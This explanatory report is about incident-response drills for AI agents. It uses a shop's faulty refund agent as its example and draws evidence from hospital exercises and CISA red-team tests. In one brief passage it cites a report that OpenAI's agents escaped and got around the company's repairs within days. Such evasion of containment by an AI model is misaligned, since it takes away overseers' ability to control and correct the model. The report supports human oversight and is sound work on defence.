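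With so few drills, the shop can list every result with its scenario. For real incidents, it can report the median time, the slowest cases and the share contained within the harm limit. The loss in each incident is often more informative than its length, since a fault that costs $10 an hour can wait until morning. The shop also needs the observer's written account of what people knew and did, because these figures don't explain delays.

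### How people game a target

Once managers judge a team by its containment time, the team has an incentive to improve the number without improving the response. The agent owner could report containment at minute 82, when he closed the refund tool, although payments continued until minute 91. An engineer could acknowledge every page and go back to sleep. A facilitator under pressure could choose a trace with an obvious fault.

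The best defence is to take the stop event from a record that the responders don't control, such as a failed test refund in the payment ledger. Dehghantanha recommends never letting a system under test grade itself, and the same advice suits a team. *Incident Management Capability Metrics* (Dorofee, Killcrece and colleagues, 2007), a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark for computer-security teams, is an older model for this approach. Evaluators look for observable evidence, some of which is required for a "yes", and they cannot give a "partial" score for the most important functions.

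The shop should also pair each speed target with a measure that gets worse if people cut corners. It can report containment times with the number of needless stops, and reconstruction times with the score on the twelve questions. Someone outside the response team should choose the traces. If the shop changes a definition, it should start a new series instead of comparing the new times with the old ones. It should also keep drill times out of bonuses and appraisals, since people who lose money over a slow drill will want easy ones.

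### Tracking repairs until a drill confirms them

Dorofee and colleagues include a follow-up step in incident response to verify that staff carried out the response actions correctly. Repair lists often omit this step and count a task as finished when somebody closes the ticket. The shop can add it by marking each repair as open, built or confirmed, and requiring a test before a repair moves from built to confirmed.

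| Finding from the refund drill | Repair | Owner | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check took 50 minutes to raise an alert | Check every 15 minutes | Payments engineer | The new check catches the original trace and several variants within 15 minutes |
| The lead searched for someone who could approve a stop | Written stop rule | Head of payments | A deputy stops refunds within the limit while the usual engineer is away |
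| Running copies ignored the closed tool | Copies reload their settings every minute | Agent owner | A test refund fails on every running copy |
| Staff matched refunds to runs by hand | Run number on every payment | Finance systems engineer | Two outsiders list all the affected runs within 30 minutes |

An engineer can test the new check and the settings on the day they are ready. Testing the stop rule requires people and an unfamiliar trace, so that test must wait until the next drill. If a repair fails its test, its status returns to "open" and it keeps its original date, so that managers can see how long the weakness has existed.

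OpenAI's experience shows why the last state matters. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents got around the July repairs within two days, and that the improvements it made after the Hugging Face attack also proved insufficient in September. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would keep its most capable models paused until it had validated the fix and run its own attacks on the system again. A shop can't always halt refunds for that long, but it can keep its old payment ceiling (£50, for example) or a person's approval in place until the repair has passed its test.

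## Whether drills improve response, and how they fail

Evidence that drills work has to come from real incidents that staff noticed sooner, contained faster or ended with less harm, because a team can confirm every repair in its drills and still do no better in its next real incident. The Kirkpatrick model, a common way to judge training, separates four levels of effect: participants liked the training, learned something, behaved differently at work, and got better results. Much of the research on drills measures only the first two.

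The best studies of drills come from hospitals. None tested drills on recorded AI runs, so the case for those drills still depends on which findings carry over from other fields.

### Manchester Arena, 2017

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, local health services had rehearsed a mass-casualty attack twice, in a tabletop exercise (Elsa) and a live one (Socrates). *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester, and compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had not.

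| What staff reported | Exercised | Had not exercised | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of their own training (average score) | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness of their own response (average score) | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.514 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination (average score) | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.858 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% | 0.793 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Of 18 such comparisons, only staff's ratings of their own training differed clearly between the groups. Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared, but did not rate their response as better. Every measure was the staff's own opinion, although the paper's abstract reports "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response.

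The survey could also have missed a real benefit. The groups were small, and some staff who had taken part in exercises said that colleagues who had not were helped by working with them, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

The interviews give more persuasive evidence of how the exercises helped. On the night of the bombing, the health service used a plan for distributing casualties that was still in development, because Socrates had shown that hospitals could cope with the numbers. One interviewee kept operating-theatre space free for head injuries, as they had learned to do in the exercise.

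Of the 28 participants in Socrates, a live exercise, 24 said it made a difference to their response, compared with five of 13 for Elsa, a discussion exercise. This favours live practice over discussion, but participants were not randomly assigned to the exercises, and Elsa was mainly for commanders.

### A randomised trial in maternity units

Southmead Hospital in Bristol began regular emergency training for all its labour-ward staff and reported a 50% fall in low Apgar scores, according to *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*. The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, and a score below 7 after five minutes counts as low. A result from one hospital can't show whether the training caused the fall, because a hospital that adopts new training early may also be improving in other ways.

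*THISTLE*, the protocol for a Scottish trial, gives this as a reason to test PROMPT, a similar training package, outside "enthusiastic early adopter" hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned 12 large maternity units to three groups, which started the training six months apart. Every unit would eventually be trained, and the staggered starts let the researchers compare trained units with those still waiting.

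*Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, a review of the evidence, reports on 87,204 births. The share of babies with low scores rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% after. When the researchers adjusted for changes over time and compared units by their assigned start dates, the odds of a low score were 21% lower with training. The 95% confidence interval ran from 37% lower to 1% higher, so the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

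Some units started the training early, others started late and two never ran it. When the researchers used the actual start dates, the odds were 1% higher with training (interval from 16% lower to 22% higher). This second analysis is closer to what happened on the wards, but it loses some of the protection of randomisation because units that started promptly may have differed from those that delayed.

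A modest benefit is still possible, but neither analysis supports anything close to the 50% reported in Bristol. Comparing raw figures from before and after the training suggested a large benefit in Bristol but would have suggested harm in Scotland, so a company that compares its own response times before and after introducing drills could be misled.

### Shorter drills, and how long the effect lasts

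Some studies of mock cardiac arrests did measure results in real patients. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes* reports that after drills began on one children's heart ward, staff gave adrenaline sooner in both drills and real arrests, and more patients survived. *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice* found that staff at another children's centre started resuscitation sooner, but it compared only 13 patients before the programme with 19 after. Both studies have the same weakness as the Bristol result. The heart-ward study notes that earlier research had mixed results, and suggests concentrating these expensive drills where arrests are most common.

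Reviews of disaster exercises find that many studies report benefits, but little of the evidence is good. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) covered 17 studies with a median of about 45 participants. All reported improvements, but about 88% had a high or very high risk of bias, often because they had no control group or relied on participants' own ratings. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covered 29 papers, found that questionnaires were among the most common measures, and called for more rigorous evaluation.

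One study in Baxter and colleagues' review tested weekly drills of about seven minutes. Over 26 weeks, staff completed more of the critical actions but did not get significantly faster. A company that wants faster responses should therefore measure response time directly, because a better checklist score may not mean staff respond faster.

The same review offers some guidance on how often to drill. In one study, a 10% gain in accuracy at sorting casualties was still present after six months. In another, quiz scores were 73% four months after training, up from 49% before it, but only 14 of the 42 participants took the later quiz. These results suggest that some learning lasts through the three months between quarterly drills. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a Saudi pilot study, recommends drilling twice a year, and the results don't show that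 quarterly drills work better.

### CISA's two red-team tests

A red team simulates an attack to test an organisation's defences. In August 2026 CISA published the results of two such tests, which it ran at the same time using similar methods. Both organisations had asked to be tested, according to *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026).

Organisation A, in government services, never noticed the intrusion. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that Organisation B, a water utility, isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

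Organisation A did receive alerts. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes analysts with thousands of false alarms, many ranked as more severe than the real ones. They reviewed some alerts the red team triggered, couldn't work out who owned the system or what it did, and marked the alerts as false positives. They had no written escalation procedure, so when they were unsure they waited. The organisation also had several security teams that couldn't see one another's alerts.

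The live test exposed the main problem because nobody told these analysts which alert mattered. A drill that began by telling them an alert was real would have missed it. Two organisations are too few to show why their outcomes differed, and WaterISAC attributes the utility's speed to its knowledge of normal activity and its defenders' authority to act, not to drills.

The red team still took full control of the utility's network and gained access to every employee's cloud email, helped by passwords stored in plain text. Isolating a computer in two minutes is a good result for that stage of the response, but it doesn't mean the organisation has contained the attack.

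### An untested plan in a real intrusion

In July 2024, attackers spent about three weeks in a US federal agency's network before its staff noticed. CISA helped respond and found that the agency had not tested its response plan for a long time. The plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. The agency couldn't give CISA remote access to its central log system, and a change-control board had to approve CISA's monitoring software before anyone could install it.

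CISA concludes that a tabletop exercise could have revealed these obstacles in advance. This is convincing because the problem appears as soon as someone asks how an outside investigator would log in, though nobody can prove what an exercise would have found.

The evidence that drills find faults is stronger than the evidence that they improve results as training, though finding a fault helps only if someone then repairs it. *Incidence management system of the healthcare institutions for disaster management* cites an earlier review that found, on limited evidence, that hospital drills helped identify problems in command, communication and patient flow.

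### Why surveys make drills look better than they are

Surveys of breach costs can compare companies that test their response plans with companies that don't. But well-run companies are more likely to hold drills and to have good logs, enough staff and fewer weaknesses, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the drills.

Suppose a survey covers 200 companies. In this invented example, drills have no effect at all.

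| | Number that drill | Number that don't drill | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 80 | 20 | $2 million |
| Badly run companies | 20 | 80 | $4 million |

The average breach costs (80 × 2 + 20 × 4) / 100 = $2.4 million at companies that drill and (20 × 2 + 80 × 4) / 100 = $3.6 million at those that don't. The survey would show drills saving $1.2 million per breach, even though they save nothing. Researchers can adjust for company size or security budget, but general competence is hard to measure, so part of the false saving usually remains. A survey of companies that have had breaches also leaves out companies that prevented one.

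### What carries over to AI agents

The following is an extrapolation from these older fields. Findings about access and authority should carry over well, because responders to an agent incident also need credentials, approvals and someone available to answer the phone.

The benefit of practising skills is less certain. A cardiac arrest calls for much the same steps each time, so a ward can rehearse a fixed sequence. Agents fail in more varied ways, but stopping runs, revoking a credential and checking the ledger help in many of those failures. Teams should repeat these steps until they are routine, and change the failure they have to diagnose from drill to drill.

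Socrates also helped because its scenario, which included a suicide bombing and 187 casualties, resembled the real attack. Recorded runs make drills realistic for failures an organisation has already had, but they help less with new ones.

A company with several response teams could run its own version of the Scottish trial by choosing at random which teams start drilling first. It would need a lot of incidents. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in the typical time to contain from 90 minutes to 60. Containment times vary widely, so assume that about two-thirds of them fall between 0.45 and 2.2 times the typical value, which corresponds to a standard deviation of σ = 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of incidents needed in each group is

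*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / (ln 1.5)² ≈ 61.

That is 122 incidents in total, about 12 years' worth for a company that has ten a year. Incidents handled by the same team are also likely to resemble one another, which raises the number further. The company can run a smaller, more practical test by giving the same unseen trace to deputies who have drilled and deputies who haven't, chosen at random, and comparing how quickly they stop the harm. This would show whether people learned something they can apply to a new case, but not whether real losses fall.

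### How a programme of drills fails

A single drill can go wrong because of a biased choice of runs, a faulty replay or a gamed metric. The failures in this table affect a whole programme. "Documented" means studies, official reports or practitioners describe the failure in exercises or security work, and "inferred" means the failure follows from reasoning about agents and drills.

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy | Basis |
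|---|---|---|---|
| Drills don't take place | The date keeps moving | Hold a shorter drill on the original date | Documented in the Scottish trial |
| No stated objective | The report lists who attended but no result | Write the question and the measure first | Documented by practitioners |
| The same incident every quarter | Times improve, then jump when a detail changes | Change the tool, the fault and the first clue | Inferred |
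| Only experts take part | Names on the on-call rota never appear in drill reports | Pick responders from the rota | Partly documented in Manchester |
| Responders know the answer | They open the right log without looking for it | Use another team's trace | Inferred |
| The drill starts after detection | Every timeline begins with an alert | Run some tests with no alert | Documented by CISA's tests |
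| Findings stay open | The same finding appears in consecutive reports | Give repairs priority over new scenarios | Documented in health emergencies |
| The system changes between drills | The version in the last report is no longer live | Recheck old findings after major changes | Inferred, with similar advice from a vendor |
| People hide mistakes | The logs show errors that nobody mentions | Leaders describe their own mistakes first | Inferred |

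In the Scottish trial, two of the 12 units never ran the training they had agreed to. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* lists obstacles identified in earlier research, including shortages of staff and money, weak coordination and organisational hierarchy. A company with the same problems might have a policy of quarterly drills but run only one or two a year.

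A stated objective prevents the aimless exercises that Donohue complained of and gives the observer something to check. Under one objective that Foard described to Hurley, a technical team must follow its written procedures and note every step it improvises. In a drill on the refund agent, each improvised step would indicate a missing instruction or one that nobody uses.

Drills with a small group of experts can look successful while most of the people who would respond remain untrained. In the Manchester survey, 50 of the 86 responders had not taken part in the recent exercises. Some of those who had taken part said that working beside them helped the colleagues who had not. If so, a company doesn't need everybody in every drill, as long as each shift has at least one person with drill experience. The next drill should include the people who missed the last one.

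#### Testing whether anyone notices

CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessments begin before detection. The red team first simulates a long, unannounced attack and measures how long it could remain in the network. It then works directly with the organisation's staff.

The shop could run a much smaller version. An employee places an order with her own card, and the finance director has someone refund it twice through the agent's account. Only the director and one security manager know. If a colleague reports the duplicate, the manager confirms it is a test before anybody shuts down the live agent, and the shop records how long detection took. If nobody has reported it after two weeks, the manager ends the test and the employee returns the money.

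This tests the accounts check and the staff who read its alerts, but not the monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, because no agent chose the second refund. It also takes very little staff time, since responders aren't involved until somebody notices.

#### Lessons that return unrepaired

Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same lessons recurred after health exercises and real emergencies, which suggests that organisations had not acted on them. Manchester was a partial exception. Staff fixed some simple problems in the two months between the Socrates exercise and the bombing, including some with the blood supply, and one interviewee said this let them concentrate on patients that night.

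In research on organisational learning, single-loop learning corrects one process, while double-loop learning also questions the policy behind it. After the duplicate-refund drill, adding the phone number of whoever could approve a stop would have been single-loop learning. The shop went further by letting the on-call engineer stop refunds without approval. If a finding returns after a repair, the shop should question the policy before it changes the procedure again.

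#### Changes and familiar scenarios

An agent updated every two weeks will have had about six new versions by the next quarterly drill. By then, the last drill's findings about tools and logs may be out of date, though its findings about people may still be valid. SimSpace's *Exposing AI Agent Failure Modes Through Structured Cyber Exercises* recommends validating quarterly, retesting automatically whenever the model, tools or permissions change, and rotating scenarios to avoid blind spots. SimSpace sells a platform for such exercises and cites no comparison of schedules, but its advice is consistent with the case for automated replay between drills.

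Familiar scenarios can hide the effect of these changes. If the shop drills duplicate refunds four times, its staff may get faster at recognising duplicate refunds but no better at working out what an unfamiliar agent is doing. The facilitator can check for this by repeating the fault with a different first clue, such as a customer's complaint instead of an accounts alert. If the team then takes twice as long to declare an incident, it had learned to recognise the alert rather than diagnose the fault.

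#### Mistakes that nobody mentions

Suppose the logs show that an engineer revoked the wrong credential and restored it four minutes later, but nobody mentions this in the debrief. The engineer may have forgotten. But if several debriefs omit logged mistakes, fear of blame is a more likely explanation.

Calling an exercise "no-fault" may not convince participants that it is. The incident lead can start the debrief by describing one of their own mistakes, and the report can refer to people by role. The observer should still record what happened at each step, because leaving out an error would also hide its cause, such as two credentials with similar names.

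### Whether drills are worth the staff time

Mahdi and colleagues warn that disaster exercises take an enormous amount of time and money. Baxter and colleagues found that several papers called their exercises cost-effective without directly comparing them with any other type. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. That ranking is about developing plans and doesn't measure the value of rehearsing them.

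The cost of the duplicate-refund drill can be hard to recover, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose eight people each spend four and a half hours on the drill and debrief, and preparation and follow-up take another 24 hours in total. That makes 60 hours, or $6,000 at an invented rate of $100 an hour. Four such drills a year would cost $24,000.

The drill's two main savings came from checking the accounts more often, which saves an average of $1,350 per incident, and from the new stop rule, which would have saved $840. If the shop has two such faults a year, it saves 2 × ($1,350 + $840) = $4,380, less than the cost of one drill. An engineer could have found the slow check without a drill by feeding the trace to the monitor, so only $1,680 of the $4,380 required one. The savings continue in later years, but later drills on the same fault will probably find less.

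The financial case for these drills therefore depends on rarer and larger losses. Suppose the agent pays 40 wrong refunds a minute and the automatic stop fails. The shop loses $3,600 a minute, so the 14 minutes saved by the stop rule are worth $50,400. If this happened once every two years, the savings would pay for four drills a year. If it happened once every eight years, they would pay for one drill a year. The shop doesn't know how often such incidents will happen, but it has to expect them at least that often to justify the expense. This calculation leaves out harm to customers and other outsiders, and preventing that harm may be the better reason to drill.

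Mixing long and short exercises may take less staff time than running a full drill every quarter. When Skryabina and colleagues wrote, hospitals in England had to hold a communications exercise every six months, a tabletop every year, and a major live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years. A company could hold one full drill a year and narrower ones in the other quarters. In a 20-minute drill, a facilitator can give the on-call engineer an unfamiliar trace and ask her to find the credential, its owner and the way to revoke it. With four participants, this takes 80 minutes of staff time, plus preparation.

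Full drills are unsuitable for checks that can be automated, such as whether a monitor catches old traces or a log field is missing. People are necessary when the result depends on whether someone believes an alert, hands over information or uses their authority to stop valuable work.

Some weaknesses can be fixed without another drill to test them. The federal agency that CISA helped had also left a known vulnerability unpatched, had no endpoint protection on one server and had missed an alert 16 days before it identified the intrusion. Practising the response would not have patched the vulnerability. If the shop already knows that nobody on the night shift can revoke the refund credential, it should grant that access first and use the next drill to test something it doesn't know.
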